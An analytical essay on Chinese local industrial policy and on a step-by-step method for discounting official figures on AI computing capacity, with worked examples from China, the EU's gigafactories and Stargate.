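A choice that suits a province can still hurt the country. *Decentralized Industrial Policy*, by Chen, Liu and Song, models this using trade among 42 industries in 31 provinces. A province gains by subsidising local substitutes for goods it used to buy from its neighbours, but the neighbours lose the sales. The country gains more from support for industries that supply many others, but the province that pays receives only part of that benefit. In the model, local subsidies worth 2.9 per cent of GDP still raised national welfare by 0.2 percentage points. Directing the same money to benefit the whole country would have doubled the gain.

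The model's apparent argument for central control depends on a planner who knows what is best for the country and acts on it. Luo and colleagues found instead that central control made policy fit worse. They looked at what Beijing actually promoted and found no evidence that it did more than local governments to favour industries that supply others.

Lan Xiaohuan, an economist at Fudan University, accepts that localities overbuild but does not think it is always a mistake. *Lan Xiaohuan on China's Local Government Competition and Overcapacity* gives several causes. Investors in a country that is catching up can see from richer countries what people will want to buy, so they crowd into the same products. Cities offer cheap land and loans during construction, and a firm that waits may lose them to a competitor or find that a new mayor has other plans. Like Xie, Lan sees following Beijing as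 the politically safe choice, even in places it doesn't suit.

Lan nevertheless sees two benefits in early overinvestment. In the 1980s and 1990s, farmers learned industrial work in inefficient local factories, which prepared China to become a major manufacturer after it joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. Overcapacity also led to price wars, which forced firms to cut costs and left the better ones dominating the market. Nobody can reliably predict which firm will do best, so Lan would rather keep competition going than try to prevent every surplus.

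Solar panels are a good test because they are a standard example of Chinese overcapacity. Central support produced a growing home market only from about 2012, according to IGCC's *How Solar Developed from the Bottom Up in China*. Until then, firms exported most of their panels. Using data from 2004 to 2020, *Ray of Hope?* (Banares-Sanchez, Burgess and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the benefits to Chinese citizens of city solar subsidies exceeded the cost by 65 per cent, even without counting environmental benefits. It also finds that subsidies for production and innovation worked better than subsidies for demand.

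This is strong evidence that local subsidies can pay off in an industry with too many factories, though solar is an industry in which China succeeded. The comparison with AI computing is imperfect because a solar manufacturer can cut its price and export unsold panels, while a remote computing centre with an unpopular chip may not find customers even at a low price. Another difference is that a data centre does not train many workers.

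Electric cars also support Lan's argument. Lu and Ma (2026), in *How Local China Built the EV Boom*, attribute the industry's rise to alliances between cities and private firms that found ways around central rules. By 2019 only 12 of roughly 100 firms that wanted to make electric cars had both approvals they needed from Beijing. NIO started by borrowing the production licence of JAC, a struggling state-owned carmaker. Hefei later invested 7 billion yuan in NIO when its share price was at a historic low, and the stake more than doubled in value within months. But Rugao, a county in Nantong, put 6.6 billion yuan into Sailin, which made almost no cars. Lu and Ma see a similar alliance in AI between DeepSeek and the city of Hangzhou, though they offer little detail.

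Chen and Tang argue instead, in *When China's Industrial Policy Works — and When It Doesn't*, that industrial policy needs a powerful agency to coordinate it. Their main example is high-speed rail. The railway ministry took over purchasing from its regional bureaus, and as the only buyer it helped Chinese firms bargain the price of a foreign train down from 350 million yuan to 250 million. China had no such agency for petrol cars and struggled for decades to make good ones. But electric cars succeeded without such an agency, which is a serious problem for this theory.

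The two accounts may suit different industries. A single buyer helps when it is already clear what to build, and many local experiments help when that still has to be worked out. China's computing centres had neither advantage, since hundreds of localities bought separately and built much the same thing.

Backing young companies is closer to a real experiment. Beraja and colleagues found that private investors were especially likely to follow a government fund into an AI firm when the fund came from the firm's home town. Officials there may know things about the firm that distant investors do not.

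Lan's argument also requires failed firms to close, and local governments often prevent this. In 2011 the solar company LDK provided 12 per cent of the tax revenue of Xinyu, a city in Jiangxi, and had created 20,000 jobs there. When it began to default the next year, local governments put in more money and helped persuade banks to rescue it. By 2016 LDK owed 51.6 billion yuan and had assets of 13.7 billion. HSMC closed much sooner, probably because it had no product and few workers to protect. Computing centres also have few workers, but many belong to city-owned companies that borrowed to build them, so closing one would force the city to admit the loss.

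## How to discount a strategy document

When a city keeps an idle computing centre open to avoid admitting a loss, the centre still counts towards the national total. Anyone estimating a country's real AI capacity must therefore reduce, or discount, some official figures. Working out what a figure measures first is better than picking a percentage that feels sceptical enough.

### Six steps

1. Identify which step the figure describes: a target, a pledge, a disbursement, installed capacity or utilisation.
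2. Remove double counting between tiers of government, and between governments and firms.
3. Put spending on a yearly basis.
4. Fix the definition, including the date, the unit and anything the figure leaves out.
5. Apply a ratio from comparable past cases, as a range.
6. Check the result against a measure the implementer does not control.

Ulanqab, in Inner Mongolia, shows how much can depend on the first of these. Xinhua reports that by mid-November 2026 the city had signed agreements for data centres with more than 25 gigawatts of computing equipment, about as much as all of China has. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) gives the national total as just over 24 gigawatts, based on the research firm SemiAnalysis's building-by-building tracking of more than 1,000 Chinese data centres.

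The signed figures also rise faster than anyone can build. In October, Inner Mongolia News put Ulanqab's signed total at over 5 million racks. Four weeks later, Xinhua put it at over 7 million, nearly half the number in use nationwide in March. The figure to use for present capacity is the computing power running in Ulanqab in November, which was 220 EFLOPS, a lot for one city.

Companies' order books need the same care. Pingzhi Information, a digital-reading company that moved into computing, announced that it had won nine tenders but had signed formal contracts for only three, according to Huxiu.

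Double counting is easy to miss because each figure may be correct. Ulanqab had 190 EFLOPS running in October and Hohhot has about 125, while Inner Mongolia reported 363 in August. The cities' machines are already in the regional total, and the regional total is part of the national one. Plans overlap too. Ulanqab's target is to pass 1,000 EFLOPS by 2030, and the energy company Envision plans a site there that would have about 1,000 on its own.

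In a spending pledge, the number of years matters as much as the sum. Alibaba pledged 380 billion yuan for AI over three years, or about 127 billion a year. Liu Xihe now expects the company to invest more than 200 billion in 2026 alone, so the pledge's yearly average is now too low an estimate.

A mistaken definition can make a forecast of supply look like an estimate of demand. IDC and Inspur forecast in September 2026 that China's AI computing power would reach 2,576.5 EFLOPS that year, according to *《2026年中国人工智能计算力发展评估报告》发布* (Zhao, 2026). Guo uses the same number as an estimate of demand for high-end computing, compares it with the 2,185 EFLOPS installed in June, and finds a shortage of about 17 per cent. If his number comes from the IDC forecast, he has compared what China had in June with what it was expected to have by December.

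The ministry's count reached 2,592 EFLOPS by the end of September, according to Xinhua's *工信部：9月底我国智能算力规模同比增长146%* (2026). It passed IDC's full-year forecast within days of the forecast's publication, which suggests that the ministry and IDC define AI computing differently.

The ratio in step five should come from the same kind of implementer at the same step. By early 2020 China's guidance funds had raised 43 per cent of their registered size, so a new local fund of 10 billion yuan might raise about 4 billion, or more in a rich coastal province. The ratio doesn't apply if a fund reports money it has already raised. The comparison also has to include failures, or it will only show how successful projects turned out.

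An analyst should multiply only by the ratios for steps that the figure has not yet passed:

Capacity in use = pledge × share paid × share of payments spent on machines × share of machines in use

For the invented city that pledged enough for 8 EFLOPS, this gives 8 × 0.625 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 1.2 EFLOPS. If the city instead reports the 4 EFLOPS it has installed, only the last ratio applies. Using all three ratios would give 0.6 EFLOPS, half the correct answer.

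### Why one discount for a whole country is wrong

No single discount works for every Chinese figure. Halving provincial GDP would be far too much, since the provinces' figures added up to about 5 per cent more than the national total. Halving the 128 billion yuan announced for HSMC's chip factory in Wuhan would still leave 64 billion for a factory that was never finished. Halving the 2017 AI plan's target for the industry's size in 2025 would make it less accurate, because the reported size was three times the target.

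Discounts vary as much within one industry. Huxiu reports that the computing company Paratera had 90 to 95 per cent of its capacity in use in 2025, while Guo puts utilisation at most mid-sized state-owned centres below half. Utilisation can also change quickly at a single centre. An Economic Daily commentary describes a project where it stayed low until the supplier's engineers tuned the system, then rose above 80 per cent.

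A fixed national discount also distorts comparisons between countries. If an analyst counts only the part of China's installed capacity that is in use but leaves the American figure at its theoretical peak, much of the gap comes from the method. American data centres have idle chips too, and the chips in use also run below their rated speed.

### China's 2,185 EFLOPS

The industry ministry's total for June 2026, 2,185 EFLOPS, illustrates the procedure. It measures installed capacity, so it needs no discount for unpaid pledges. It is a national count rather than a sum of provincial claims. Because it measures equipment rather than spending, it doesn't need to be converted to a yearly figure.

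The total is a theoretical peak, apparently at FP16, the 16-bit format that CAICT specified for the previous year's figure. Internet Info Agency (2026) reports a second official total for the same date from Hu Jianbo, who heads the National Institute of Data Development. His figure is 2,400 EFLOPS, about 10 per cent higher. Both totals cover largely the same machines, so the gap between them is a minimum estimate of the error in either.

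A reader who wants a utilisation rate has at least three to choose from. Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026) gives the highest, which comes from the same ministry data as the total.

| Rate | What it describes | Result (EFLOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | AI centres, as estimated by Inspur and Tencent Cloud | about 660 |
| 36.8% | Card-hours used in 2025, credited to CAICT | about 800 |
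| 71.4% | "Overall utilization rate" of all computing facilities | about 1,560 |

The ministry's announcement does not define its rate, which covers ordinary data centres as well as AI ones and may count filled racks. Sceptics tend to prefer the lower rates, but neither 660 nor 800 EFLOPS is an estimate of China's usable AI capacity.

One problem with card-hours is that an hour on a slow chip counts the same as an hour on a fast one. Suppose a country has equal numbers of two kinds of chip, one four times as fast as the other. If customers use the fast chips 70 per cent of the time and the slow ones 4 per cent, they are using 37 per cent of the card-hours but 57 per cent of the computing power.

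China probably resembles this example. *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short* (Liang, 2026) reports shortages of advanced computing while part of the lower- and mid-tier capacity is underused. If the idle chips are slower than average, 36.8 per cent understates the share of computing power in use. The card-hour figure also probably covers only a minority of China's AI chips.

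The dates don't match either. The card-hours are for 2025, and *China's intelligent computing power ranks among the world's top* (Gu, 2025) reports that China had 788 EFLOPS in the middle of that year. Almost two-thirds of the June 2026 total was therefore less than a year old, if the counts are comparable. New centres often open half empty, but demand grew very quickly, so the error could be in either direction. Using the total for the end of 2025, which CCPIT gives as 1,590 EFLOPS, would bring the dates closer but leave the other problems.

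A well-run cluster training a large model achieves 40 to 50 per cent of its theoretical peak speed, so even 800 EFLOPS of busy chips would perform perhaps 320 to 400 EFLOPS of useful calculations. But Tencent Cloud's 30 per cent already allows for chips running below their rated speed, so applying this reduction to the 660 would count it twice.

The total counts only domestic equipment, so it leaves out computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. Liu Xihe puts investment in data centres in Johor, in southern Malaysia, at $49 billion, about a third of it with Chinese backing. Some of China's best models may depend on data centres like these.

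A utilisation rate also measures only the capacity in use, not the capacity available. It counts a good chip that nobody rented last month as zero, even though that chip is still available, just as it does an unpopular chip that may never be usable because it lacks working software.

A better estimate would break the total down by type of operator. Guo gives market shares for three types, and the remainder presumably belongs to the fourth, local state-owned platforms. The usage ranges below are rough assumptions, informed by the evidence in the last column.

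| Operator | Market share | Assumed share of capacity in use | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecoms companies | 28% | 50–80% | Profitable overall; no published rate |
| Public cloud companies | 25% | 80–95% | Alibaba reports almost no idle chips |
| Computing service companies | 22% | 30–90% | From struggling small centres to Paratera |
| Local state-owned platforms | 25% | 25–45% | Guo's range for most mid-sized state-owned centres |

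Weighting each range by market share gives 47 to 77 per cent, or about 1,000 to 1,700 EFLOPS of rated capacity in use. This assumes that market shares match shares of computing power, which they may not. The range is wide, and a utilisation rate for the telecoms and service companies would narrow it most. The National Data Administration may already have one. Its monitoring platform covers 1,450 of the 2,450 EFLOPS that it counted in July 2026, according to TMTPost's *截至7月底中国智算总规模达到245万PFLOPS* (2026).

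Readers can also check the installed total against outside estimates, which usually convert chips into equivalents of Nvidia's H100. Nvidia rates that chip at just under a thousandth of an EFLOPS at FP16, so the total of 2,185 EFLOPS is about 2.2 million H100s. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* arrives at about 2.7 million by counting chips, including Western cloud computing that Chinese firms rent. The research group Epoch AI's estimates of smuggled chips imply a total of roughly 2 million at the end of 2025, when the official figure was equivalent to 1.6 million.

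The official total therefore passes this test and may even be low. A reader who wants to know how many AI chips China has installed should hardly discount it. For the number in use, a discount of a quarter to a half is easier to defend than one of two-thirds.

Neither answer shows how many companies could train a very large model, which depends on the number of big clusters. Guancha cites a ministry count of 42 clusters with at least 10,000 chips each. The remaining capacity may serve millions of users well without helping to train such a model.

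### One European and one American figure

The EU plans seven AI gigafactories costing about €30 billion, but it has committed only about €1 billion of its own money. The plan is part of the €200 billion InvestAI programme, so adding the two sums would count the same money twice. If the whole €30 billion arrived between July 2026 and the planned opening in mid-2028, funding would average about €15 billion a year, of which about €0.5 billion would be committed EU money.

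The EU's chip plants are the nearest comparable case. The Commission had approved 39 per cent of the subsidies that member states expected to give to 13 pioneering plants. Intel's withdrawal then removed more than a third of the planned investment, leaving at most 65 per cent. Applying those ratios to the gigafactories' minimum of 600,000 chips gives roughly 230,000 to 390,000, though installed capacity is zero until someone builds a site. This range is a guess from a single programme, and chip plants take longer to build than data centres.

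An outside check should look for chip orders and grid connections, which cost money, rather than further expressions of interest. Guo puts Europe's share of the world's computing power at 6.1 per cent at the end of 2025, but none of that came from the gigafactories.

Stargate's $500 billion, or 10 gigawatts, is also a pledge. Spread evenly over four years, it would be $125 billion a year. OpenAI's payments to Oracle and Oracle's spending on data centres are partly the same money, so a total in dollars could count some of it twice. Gigawatts are a safer measure.

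OpenAI had about 1.9 gigawatts of computing at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*. Much of it came from Microsoft and other suppliers outside Stargate, so it does not count as 19 per cent of that programme, but it does show how fast the company can expand. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power rose from the equivalent of 103,000 H100s in 2023 to 386,000 in 2024 and 1.7 million in 2025.

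That record gives reason to expect Stargate to grow beyond the 2 per cent it had opened by September 2025. If OpenAI's power supply doubled every year from 1.9 gigawatts, it would pass 10 gigawatts during 2028. If lenders keep funding the project, the pledge may therefore need to be discounted more for delay than for size. SemiAnalysis expects the United States to have 56 gigawatts of data centres of all kinds by the end of 2026, so 10 gigawatts would be a large but plausible addition.

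### Measures the implementer does not control

Chip counts start with what manufacturers ship and produce. The analyst adds imports, domestic output and smuggled chips, then converts everything to a common unit. Smuggling is the largest source of error for China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the number of chips smuggled through 2025 between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents, with a middle estimate of 660,000, about a third of China's total.

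Customs records give some idea of the route. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap may reflect smuggling, since it is easier to deceive one customs office than two, but records can also disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third country.

The conversion adds another error because it compares chips by their maximum speed at 8-bit calculations and ignores differences in memory and software, as Epoch AI acknowledges. This makes it more accurate for training models than for running them, and it probably overstates the performance of chips with poor software.

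A second ChinaTalk article instead estimates how much computing Chinese AI services would need. It reaches about 2.8 million H100s, close to the 2.7 million from the chip count. The two analysts didn't share their numbers beforehand, but ChinaTalk admits that the demand estimate involved much more guesswork and that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to match.

Estimates of China's share of world computing differ more. Guo gives 14.5 per cent for the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* gives just over 5 per cent, counting leading AI chips that Chinese companies own but leaving some out. If it leaves out smuggled chips, adding Epoch AI's middle estimate of them would raise the share to about 7.5 per cent, half of Guo's figure. Some of the remaining gap may come from counting different kinds of computing. On Epoch AI's count, five American companies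 together own 71 per cent of the world total, so China is far behind on either figure.

Satellite images can show whether a data centre exists. Cottier and Bye (2026) combined them with Huawei's documents in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* to study one of China's largest AI sites, in Inner Mongolia. They estimate that the site can supply up to 286 megawatts to AI equipment and has roughly 7 per cent of the computing power of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee. The power figure is a maximum because images can reveal new buildings and cleared villages, but not which chips are inside or whether they are in use.

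Where authorities publish permits for buildings, generators and grid connections, these can help analysts estimate a site's power supply before it opens. A permit shows what a developer is allowed to build, so it doesn't prove that the capacity has been installed. Building-level data are particularly valuable for China because, according to Everlyn and colleagues, published estimates of its data-centre capacity differ by a factor of 15.

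Company accounts are harder to inflate than a local plan, because auditors check them and investors can sue. Huxiu reports that the data-centre operator Sinnet installed 26,000 racks in 2025, a company record, but had filled only about 60 per cent of its racks and lost 759 million yuan. A local government reporting on the same year could have mentioned only the number of racks installed.

Capital spending is a weaker measure of computing power. Liu Xihe expects Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance to spend at least 680 billion yuan combined in 2026, but these are plans, and ByteDance, a private company, publishes no full accounts. Chinese buyers also pay several times the foreign price for some advanced chips, according to Guo. The same budget therefore buys less computing in China than in the United States.

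Model performance is closer to what most people mean by AI capacity. Anyone can test a released model, and a local official cannot improve its score by reporting more racks. But a good model shows only that a company had enough computing power, not where it was or how much the country has. Developers may also train for the tests, or train their model on answers from a competitor's model.

Productivity is the best but slowest test of whether AI helps the economy. Gains may take years to appear, so their absence in 2026 would not show that AI is useless. In *China's next five-year bet on AI*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Berlin think tank MERICS prefers to look at output per worker in each industry rather than the number of robots deployed. But output per worker also rises and falls for reasons unrelated to AI, and China's local output figures have been inflated in the past.

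### Discounting too much

Doubts about Chinese plans have been wrong before. Made in China 2025, a ten-year industrial policy launched in 2015, aimed to reduce China's dependence on foreign technology. The United States Studies Centre (USSC) in Sydney judges it largely successful, particularly in electric vehicles, rail equipment and renewable power. Results were more mixed in aviation and integrated circuits, though the plan expanded manufacturing and gained market share.

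An analyst who had cut every target in that plan by two-thirds would have badly underestimated the car industry. Electric-car firms and their city partners often had to work around central rules, so the plan may not have caused all of the industry's success. But a discount is meant to estimate what exists, so the factories count regardless of who deserves the credit.

AI chips resemble integrated circuits, an industry in which China still depends on advanced manufacturing that it has not mastered and that foreign governments restrict. Robots and connected cars are more like the industries in which Chinese firms quickly cut costs and expanded. A forecast for AI Plus should therefore discount the chip goals more than the device goals.

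China's strongest AI models are another reason for caution. Everlyn and colleagues place the country at the global frontier, citing the openly released GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, and report that ByteDance's Doubao has 345 million monthly users. Liu Xihe notes that companies led model development, while the government was more active in computing centres and chips. Empty racks in a county data centre are therefore poor evidence about Kimi's developer, Moonshot AI, which was short of computing power.

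This success may have depended partly on foreign technology. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot of training on the output of Anthropic's models and obtaining advanced Nvidia servers. Liu finds the first claim ambiguous but calls the use of foreign computing an open secret in the industry. Moonshot has a strong model even if both accusations are true. The accusations matter more for predicting whether it could build the next one without foreign technology.

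Discounting Chinese figures too much can do as much harm as discounting them too little. A government that believes every figure may spend heavily to match capacity that doesn't exist, while one that dismisses them all may assume that its export controls have worked and be surprised by the next Chinese model. Everlyn and colleagues call "China is big" and "China is empty" equally lazy assumptions. Both can be partly true, since a country can build many data centres and leave many of them empty.

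### What an unreliable plan still reveals

The numbers in a plan can help predict what people will do even when they are useless as measurements. Arcesati describes the AI Plus targets as signals to officials and companies about where to direct their efforts. Nobody has explained how to measure 70 per cent "penetration", but USSC expects the 2027 deadline to push institutions to start AI projects quickly. Many local governments are short of cash, so the cheapest projects that count as AI are likely to come first.

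Comparing successive plans shows what leaders think went wrong. If Beijing had been satisfied with how localities were building computing infrastructure, it would have had little reason to ask for "orderly" construction in the 2026–2030 plan.

The unit used in a plan also suggests which figures will become unreliable next. Cities built racks when their superiors were counting them. In November 2025 Ulanqab published a three-year plan to become a "Token capital", and by May 2026 Inner Mongolia had opened a platform for trading tokens, with the city as its main base. Ulanqab's token figures will probably grow quickly. Before comparing them with anyone else's, an analyst should find out whether they count tokens customers paid for, tokens the machines produced, or tokens the machines could produce if they ran all day.
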